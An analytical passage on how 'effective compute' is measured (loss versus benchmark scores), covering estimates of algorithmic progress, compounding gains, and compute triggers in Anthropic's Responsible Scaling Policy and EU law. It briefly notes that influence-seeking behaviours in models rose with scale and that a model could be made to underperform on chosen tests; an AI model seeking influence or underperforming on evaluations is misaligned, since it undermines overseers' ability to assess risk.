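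Post-training probably explains much of the difference between benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues found that base models were already close to the limit on MMLU-Pro but well below it on mathematics and instruction following. The horizontal axis leaves out post-training compute. Counting it would lower the gain on every benchmark by the same factor, so the ratios between the gains would stay the same.

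Scores on two tests of the same ability agreed more closely. Zhang and colleagues compared 90 models' scores on AIME 2025 and MATH-500, a subset of the MATH problems, to check whether AIME questions had leaked. A leak should have made models released after the competition score unusually high on AIME, but they found no statistically significant shift (p = 0.15).

They also ran a principal component analysis, in which three components explained about 95% of the variance but only the first rose clearly with compute. Ruan and colleagues found that the later components also rise with compute within a family. The two analyses used different benchmarks, so their components differ, but both results can be right despite the apparent conflict. If one recipe improves mathematics faster than knowledge and another does the reverse, each family can follow a straight line while the pooled data show no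 trend. Compute would then account for the first component, and the choice of recipe for most of the others.

### Subjects and dialects that improve at different rates

Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, measured how gaps between kinds of text change with scale. They trained 255 models with 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOP, 85 on each of three datasets. If loss on each kind of text follows a power law, the ratio of two losses does too:

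L₁ / L₂ = γ × C^Δ

Here γ sets the initial gap, and Δ is the difference between the rates of improvement. If L₁ is the higher loss, the gap narrows when Δ is negative and widens when it is positive.

On MMLU, the gaps between subjects narrowed as compute increased. Models trained on openly licensed text did 29% worse on the humanities than on science and mathematics at 10¹⁸ FLOP, but the two were within 5% of each other at 10²⁰. Among varieties of English, the gap with American English narrowed for Canadian English, stayed about the same for Singaporean English and widened for Nigerian and Sri Lankan English. Models improved faster on varieties with more English speakers online, with a correlation of 0.82 to 0.84 across ten varieties.

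Gaps between tasks can widen within one recipe and still fit a single quantity, because each task can have its own curve. But when tasks improve at different rates, a single quantity is harder to maintain across a change of recipe. On one dataset, loss fell from 2.45 to 1.56 on science and mathematics and from 3.16 to 1.61 on the humanities as compute grew a hundredfold. By a rough calculation, a recipe worth ten times as much compute would have to cut loss by about 20% on science and mathematics and about 29% on the humanities. A recipe that cut both by 10% would be worth about 2.9 times as much compute on science and mathematics but only about 2.1 times as much on the humanities.

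The comparison between datasets is better evidence that there are several quantities. At 10²⁰ FLOP, the humanities were still 12% behind on a dataset of filtered web pages, but only 4% behind on one that mixed web pages with synthetic text. Unless the overall level of loss accounts for the difference, one compute figure can't describe both subjects. The models are tiny by current standards, and the convergence suggests that larger ones might differ less on school and university subjects, but the results for varieties of English don't suggest a similar convergence.

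Held and colleagues also report that some risky behaviours, such as those related to gaining influence, became more common with scale, while adversarial ones did not. If a measure stays flat as scale increases, it can't be used to calculate implied compute.

### Which studies calculate implied compute

Most of these studies contain the ingredients for an agreement test but don't combine them.

| Study | What it reports | Implied compute for each task |
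|---|---|---|
| Ruan and colleagues | Llama 2 compute that would match a predicted score | Calculated, but not compared between tasks |
| Maia Polo and colleagues | Scores predicted from parameters, tokens and family | Possible by inverting the fitted curves |
| Kearns | Latent factors and parameter counts | Not possible without adding compute data |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | One capability value, which converts to compute | Possible from the residuals and slopes |
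| Zhang and colleagues | The top scores at each level of compute | Possible where the limit isn't flat |
| Held and colleagues | Loss on each subject or variety of English | Possible by inverting each loss curve |

The data of Ruan and colleagues come closest to what a proper test needs, since they include compute and several benchmark scores for many recipes. However, the reference family, Llama 2, has only three models spanning a factor of ten in compute, so many scores fall outside its range and give only upper or lower limits on effective compute. Pythia has eight models over a much wider range, but they are too weak to score above chance on MMLU. A family with Pythia's compute range and scores typical of modern models would allow a much more precise test. Leading models would be harder to use as references because companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish how much compute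 they used.

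## What the choice does to estimates of progress and to safety policies

Published estimates of how fast training becomes more efficient range from about 3 to 16 times a year. The estimates differ in their measures of performance, models, periods and statistics, so nobody knows how much of the gap comes from the measure. The choice of measure has a more direct effect on safety policies that require new tests whenever effective compute rises by some factor. A company that measures effective compute by loss could skip a round of tests that task scores would have triggered.

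### Yearly rates and their yardsticks

Epoch AI has collected the main estimates for language models, and its researcher Anson Ho, who worked on several of them, has added an overall guess.

| Estimate | What counts as equal performance | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Equal perplexity on text | 3 | 1.5 to 64 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) | Equal value on a capability index | 6 | 2 to 50 |
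| Scher, for MIRI (2025) | Equal average score on several benchmarks | 16 (median) | 2 to 200 |
| Anson Ho's overall guess | No single measure | 10 | 2 to 50 |

Scher's range is for his overall guess of 20. The paper's range for the capability index starts at 1, which would mean no gain.

The table is only weak evidence that efficiency rises faster on tasks than on loss, because the ranges overlap so much that a true rate of 5 times a year on every measure would fit all of them. A faster rise on tasks would make sense, since post-training and carefully chosen data can raise task scores much more than they lower loss. But Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), whose estimate includes some gains from post-training, also arrived at 3 times a year, with an interval from 2 to 40.

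Statistical choices alone can produce gaps this large. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* calculates the yearly gain as

gain = e^(Δb / k)

where Δb is the yearly rise in the index at fixed training compute, and k is how much the index rises with the logarithm of compute in a reference family. The averages are 0.297 and 0.168, which give a gain of about 6. With Llama 2 alone as the reference family the gain is 4, and with Llama 3.1 alone it is 20, although the index is the same. According to Epoch AI, two other methods applied to the same index gave central estimates of 10 and 20.

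The estimates also cover different models. Ho and colleagues studied pretraining between 2012 and 2023, while Scher used models from 2023 to 2025, many of which had reasoning training. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* excludes models that its researchers believe were distilled, while Scher includes them.

Scher's method finds the smallest amount of training compute that any model has needed to reach a given score, and tracks how fast that amount falls. A few unusual models can distort the result. Epoch AI gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, efficiency would improve by a factor of 5¹², or more than 200 million, in a year. More likely, xAI, the developer of Grok 4, had used its compute less efficiently than OpenAI.

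Anson Ho and colleagues avoided this problem but had to assume that all developers were equally efficient at any given time. Whitfill argues that this assumption could make their estimate much too high or too low, and Ho accepts that the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower.

### A comparison on the same models

To isolate the effect of measuring by loss or by task performance, researchers would need one set of base models released over several years and one reference family with models of several sizes. They would measure every model's loss on the same text and its scores on the same tasks, convert both into effective compute, and fit the same kind of trend to each. They would then test the same models on the tasks again after post-training.

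Suppose the results looked like this:

| Models and measure | Gain per year |
|---|---|
| Base models, matched on loss | 3 |
| Base models, matched on tasks | 5 |
| Post-trained models, matched on tasks | 9 |

The difference between 3 and 5 would come from the choice of measure, and the difference between 5 and 9 from post-training. Comparing Ho and colleagues' estimate with Scher's is more like comparing 3 with 9, and the two estimates also rely on different models and statistics.

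Using the same models also helps because an error in a model's training compute changes both of its gains by the same factor. Researchers could therefore find out how much the choice of measure matters without knowing the new models' training compute. They would still need access to the base models, which rules out most leading models, and tasks on which both the oldest and the newest models get informative scores.

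### Multiplying yearly gains

Small differences in a yearly rate compound into large ones over many years. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. Over six years, a gain of 3 times a year compounds to about 730 times, 10 times a year to a million times, and 16 times a year to 17 million times. Anson Ho finds it hard to believe that new algorithms produced a million-fold gain, because the two models' designs aren't that different. Epoch AI suggests that the main explanations are better data and gains that grow with scale.

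Multiplication is valid under a strict condition. Let c₀(p), c₁(p) and c₂(p) be the compute that the recipes of three successive years need to reach performance p. Then

c₀(p) / c₁(p) × c₁(p) / c₂(p) = c₀(p) / c₂(p)

The left side multiplies the two yearly gains, and the right side is the gain over both years. The middle term, c₁, cancels only if both yearly gains use the same measure and the same level of performance. If a researcher measures one year's gain by loss and the next year's by a benchmark, c₁ stands for two different amounts of compute, and the product is not the two-year gain on either measure.

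Researchers have to replace benchmarks when models reach the maximum score. A participant in an online debate about algorithmic progress objected that gains measured on successive benchmarks don't compound. If a farm grows ten times as many apples one year, ten times as many oranges the next and ten times as many pears the year after, it doesn't have a thousand times as much fruit.

The same can happen with AI. Suppose new methods bring a tenfold gain in recall one year, in mathematics the next and in programming the year after, and each leaves the other two abilities unchanged. Someone who takes only the largest gain each year and multiplies the three will get 1,000, but the final recipe has a gain of just 10 on each ability. The geometric mean of the gains across all three abilities is about 2.15 each year, and multiplying those yearly means gives the correct total of 10.

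A capability index doesn't fully solve this problem. It assumes capability is a single quantity, so a model that does well on new programming tests also gets credit for older abilities that nobody tested.

Another participant replied that most improvements keep helping in later years, as transformers and reasoning training do. I think this is right for changes in architecture, but less so for training data that developers chose to suit particular tests. The critic also cited a direct comparison on perplexity, in which six years of refinements to the transformer had the same effect as about five times as much compute, or only 1.3 times a year. That comparison used the same data for both versions and left out mixture-of-experts layers, so it excludes some of the largest gains.

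Even on a single measure, the gains from separate improvements may not multiply. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites experiments by Gundlach and colleagues on several refinements of the transformer. The gains measured one at a time multiply to a factor of 3.5, but the refinements together increased loss-matched effective compute by a factor of only 1.3.

### What ten times more effective compute buys

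A million-fold gain also says little about what an AI system could do. In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, Ryan Greenblatt tries to translate effective compute into more familiar terms, for AI systems that already match the best human experts. He guesses that a tenfold increase could buy all of the following together:

- about 3 times as many copies running in parallel
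- about 1.25 times the speed
- an improvement in ability of about 1.2 standard deviations, measured against the people in a given profession

He also describes the improvement in ability as a 20-fold rise in rank, such as from the 1,000th best software engineer to the 50th. He thinks standard deviations are a better guide than rank for abilities well above the human range, because the best Go programs are further ahead of people than a steady rise in rank would predict.

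The figure of 1.2 comes partly from exam results. Greenblatt estimates that GPT-4 had 10 to 30 times as much effective compute as GPT-3.5 and did about one standard deviation better. But the improvement was 0.5 standard deviations on the SAT, a US college entrance exam, and almost three times as large, 1.4, on the verbal part of the GRE, a graduate entrance exam. Other comparisons vary even more. Greenblatt gets 2 to 4 standard deviations per tenfold increase from a training run of AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself.

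Greenblatt uses these figures to estimate progress in the first year after AI systems take over AI research. His median guess is a million-fold increase in effective compute, which would mean roughly a thousand times as many copies, four times the speed and 7 standard deviations more ability. This is about five years of progress at his estimated current rate of 15 times a year, which includes growth in training compute. The result is uncertain because both the yearly rate and the conversion from compute to ability are uncertain. He calls the post more speculative than his usual work and says the standard deviation figure has "huge error bars".

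Redwood Research also describes a way to estimate progress without using effective compute or converting between loss, compute and ability. If AI systems took two years to go from the level of a median employee at an AI company to that of its best researchers, five years' worth of progress would be two and a half more steps of that size. This assumes that the same trend continues far beyond the level of the best people.

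### A trigger based on loss

Some AI companies have used effective compute to decide when to test their models for dangerous capabilities. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, Anthropic (2023) committed to testing after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during training. It also aimed for its tests to give a warning while a model was still at least a sixfold increase away from becoming dangerous. Because this buffer was larger than the interval between tests, a test should have caught the model before it became dangerous.

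Anthropic defined effective compute as roughly the compute that would have been needed to train a model without improvements to pretraining or fine-tuning techniques. It planned to track this through "the scaling of model capabilities (e.g. cross-entropy loss on a test set)". The definition includes gains from fine-tuning, but cross-entropy loss (prediction loss) mostly doesn't reflect them.

Suppose a company tests a model and measures a loss of 2.125 nats and a score of 60% on a reasoning benchmark. On the invented curves from earlier sections, both correspond to 10²³ FLOP. The company then gives the model reasoning training, which raises its loss slightly and its score a lot.

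| | Loss | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 2.125 nats | 60% |
| After reasoning training | 2.135 nats | 80% |
| Effective compute after, relative to before | 0.85 times | 4.5 times |

The model's effective compute has fallen by 15% as measured by loss but risen 4.5-fold as measured by task performance, so a trigger set at a fourfold increase would require new tests only under the task measure. The loss would have to fall to about 2.045 nats to set off the loss-based trigger.

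As a separate safeguard for this case, Anthropic's policy included a commitment to test its models every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. Under such a policy, the company in the example would test the new model within three months, although a trigger that used task scores would require the tests immediately.

The safety buffer is also less reliable if the company measures it with loss. If a new recipe raises effective compute fourfold on loss and 12-fold on a dangerous task, the model would exceed, between two tests, a sixfold buffer. This can happen whenever the factor by which effective compute rises on the task is more than 1.5 times the factor on loss.

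A loss-based trigger can also require unnecessary tests. In the mixture-of-experts example, going from a dense model to 128 experts raised effective compute tenfold when measured by loss but only 2.2-fold when measured by performance on mathematics. The trigger would require tests even if the dangerous ability depended mainly on mathematics. Unnecessary tests take time and money, but missing a dangerous ability could do far more harm.

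### From loss to tasks, and out of the policy

Anthropic revised the policy in October 2024. It kept the fourfold trigger but extended the calendar check from three months to six, because the shorter interval had left its teams too little time for thorough work. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) also records that the revision removed the sixfold buffer, because Anthropic had concluded that the science of evaluations was too immature to determine the buffer's exact size.

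By May 2025, Anthropic explicitly defined effective compute by task performance. A fourfold increase meant as much improvement on relevant tasks as the baseline model would get from four times as much training compute. Anthropic planned to track effective compute during pretraining with a weighted combination of datasets in areas such as coding and science, which could still mean measuring loss on those datasets.

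The weights given to different tasks could determine whether a model meets the trigger for further testing. Suppose a new model's effective compute rises eightfold on coding and twofold on science. With equal weights, the geometric average is a fourfold rise, which is enough to require further testing. With three quarters of the weight on science, the average is a 2.8-fold rise, which is not enough.

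The measure still did not include post-training. Anthropic used the six-month check to account for fine-tuning and other ways of getting more out of a model because it had no metric that could estimate their effect more precisely. It called measuring effective compute an open research question and warned that it might replace effective compute as its metric.

The same version used effective compute to define a dangerous speed of AI progress. It set a threshold for AI systems that could cause two years' worth of progress in one, and estimated the normal rate from 2018 to 2024 as

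4.2 × 2.8 × 3 ≈ 35 times a year

The calculation multiplies the growth in training compute, the efficiency gain estimated by Ho and colleagues, and an informal guess for post-training. Together these give a factor of 35 a year, so two years of progress would be 35², which Anthropic rounded to about 1,000. This combines a gain measured on loss with one that makes sense only on tasks. The result is also sensitive to the guess, and would be about 550 if post-training contributed a factor of 2 a year instead of 3.

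In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, has no effective-compute trigger and mentions the term only in its changelog. It instead requires a report on the risks of the company's models every three to six months, and a separate analysis when the company releases a significantly more capable model. This avoids relying on a misleading number but leaves more to the company's judgment.

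One of Anthropic's thresholds for automated AI research still involves a doubling of the rate of progress, now in "aggregate capabilities". Its example of doubling still combines compute and algorithmic efficiency. If each improves threefold a year, the "effective scaleup" is ninefold, and double that rate would be 81-fold a year. Anthropic acknowledges that the threshold has been difficult to turn into something it can measure.

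Like Anthropic, other companies have used effective compute to choose when to test their models. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) cites OpenAI's safety framework from 2023 and Google DeepMind's from 2024 as examples.

### Does effective compute track risk?

Heim and Koessler, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, argue that effective compute is only as good a guide to risk as the performance measure used to define it, such as a benchmark. If that measure is loss, they consider effective compute about as good a guide as training compute. They also warn that the term "effective compute" can make a measure seem more comprehensive than it is, because the term appears to combine compute and capability. A company might then underestimate the need for a proper risk assessment.

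I think the argument is right about benchmarks but slightly too harsh on loss. Loss-matched effective compute at least adjusts for more efficient pretraining, which a count of operations doesn't. In their own comparison of metrics, Heim and Koessler rate the correlation with risk as medium for training compute and medium to high for loss. But neither measure would capture the reasoning training in the example above.

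For regulators, effective compute has further drawbacks. A developer can estimate training compute before training begins, but can only forecast performance. Outsiders may need confidential information to check an effective compute figure, and a company could deliberately make a model do badly on the chosen tests. Heim and Koessler therefore recommend effective compute for internal use but advise against using it in regulation for now. They are more hopeful about the long run and suggest that an agreed basket of benchmarks might make it something like GDP per capita for AI.

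The choice of measure still affects laws that use training compute, because models trained with the threshold amount of compute become more capable as methods improve. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. To keep performance at the threshold the same after two years, regulators would have to lower it to about 10²⁴ FLOP if efficiency tripled each year, but to about 4 × 10²² FLOP if efficiency rose 16-fold each year. The lower figure would cover even the 3.8-billion-parameter model in the European Commission's guidelines. Heim and Koessler also point out reasons to raise a threshold over time, such as evidence that the models it covers pose little risk.

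A similar question arises for proposals to cap the size of training runs. One proposed international agreement would set the cap at 10²⁴ FLOP and restrict research on algorithms, on the grounds that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. Forethought replies that if most of this efficiency gain comes from methods that work better at larger scales, a cap alone would be more effective than the threefold figure suggests. But the evidence that gains depend on scale mainly concerns pretraining loss, and Forethought considers it deeply uncertain whether gains in task performance do so in the same way.
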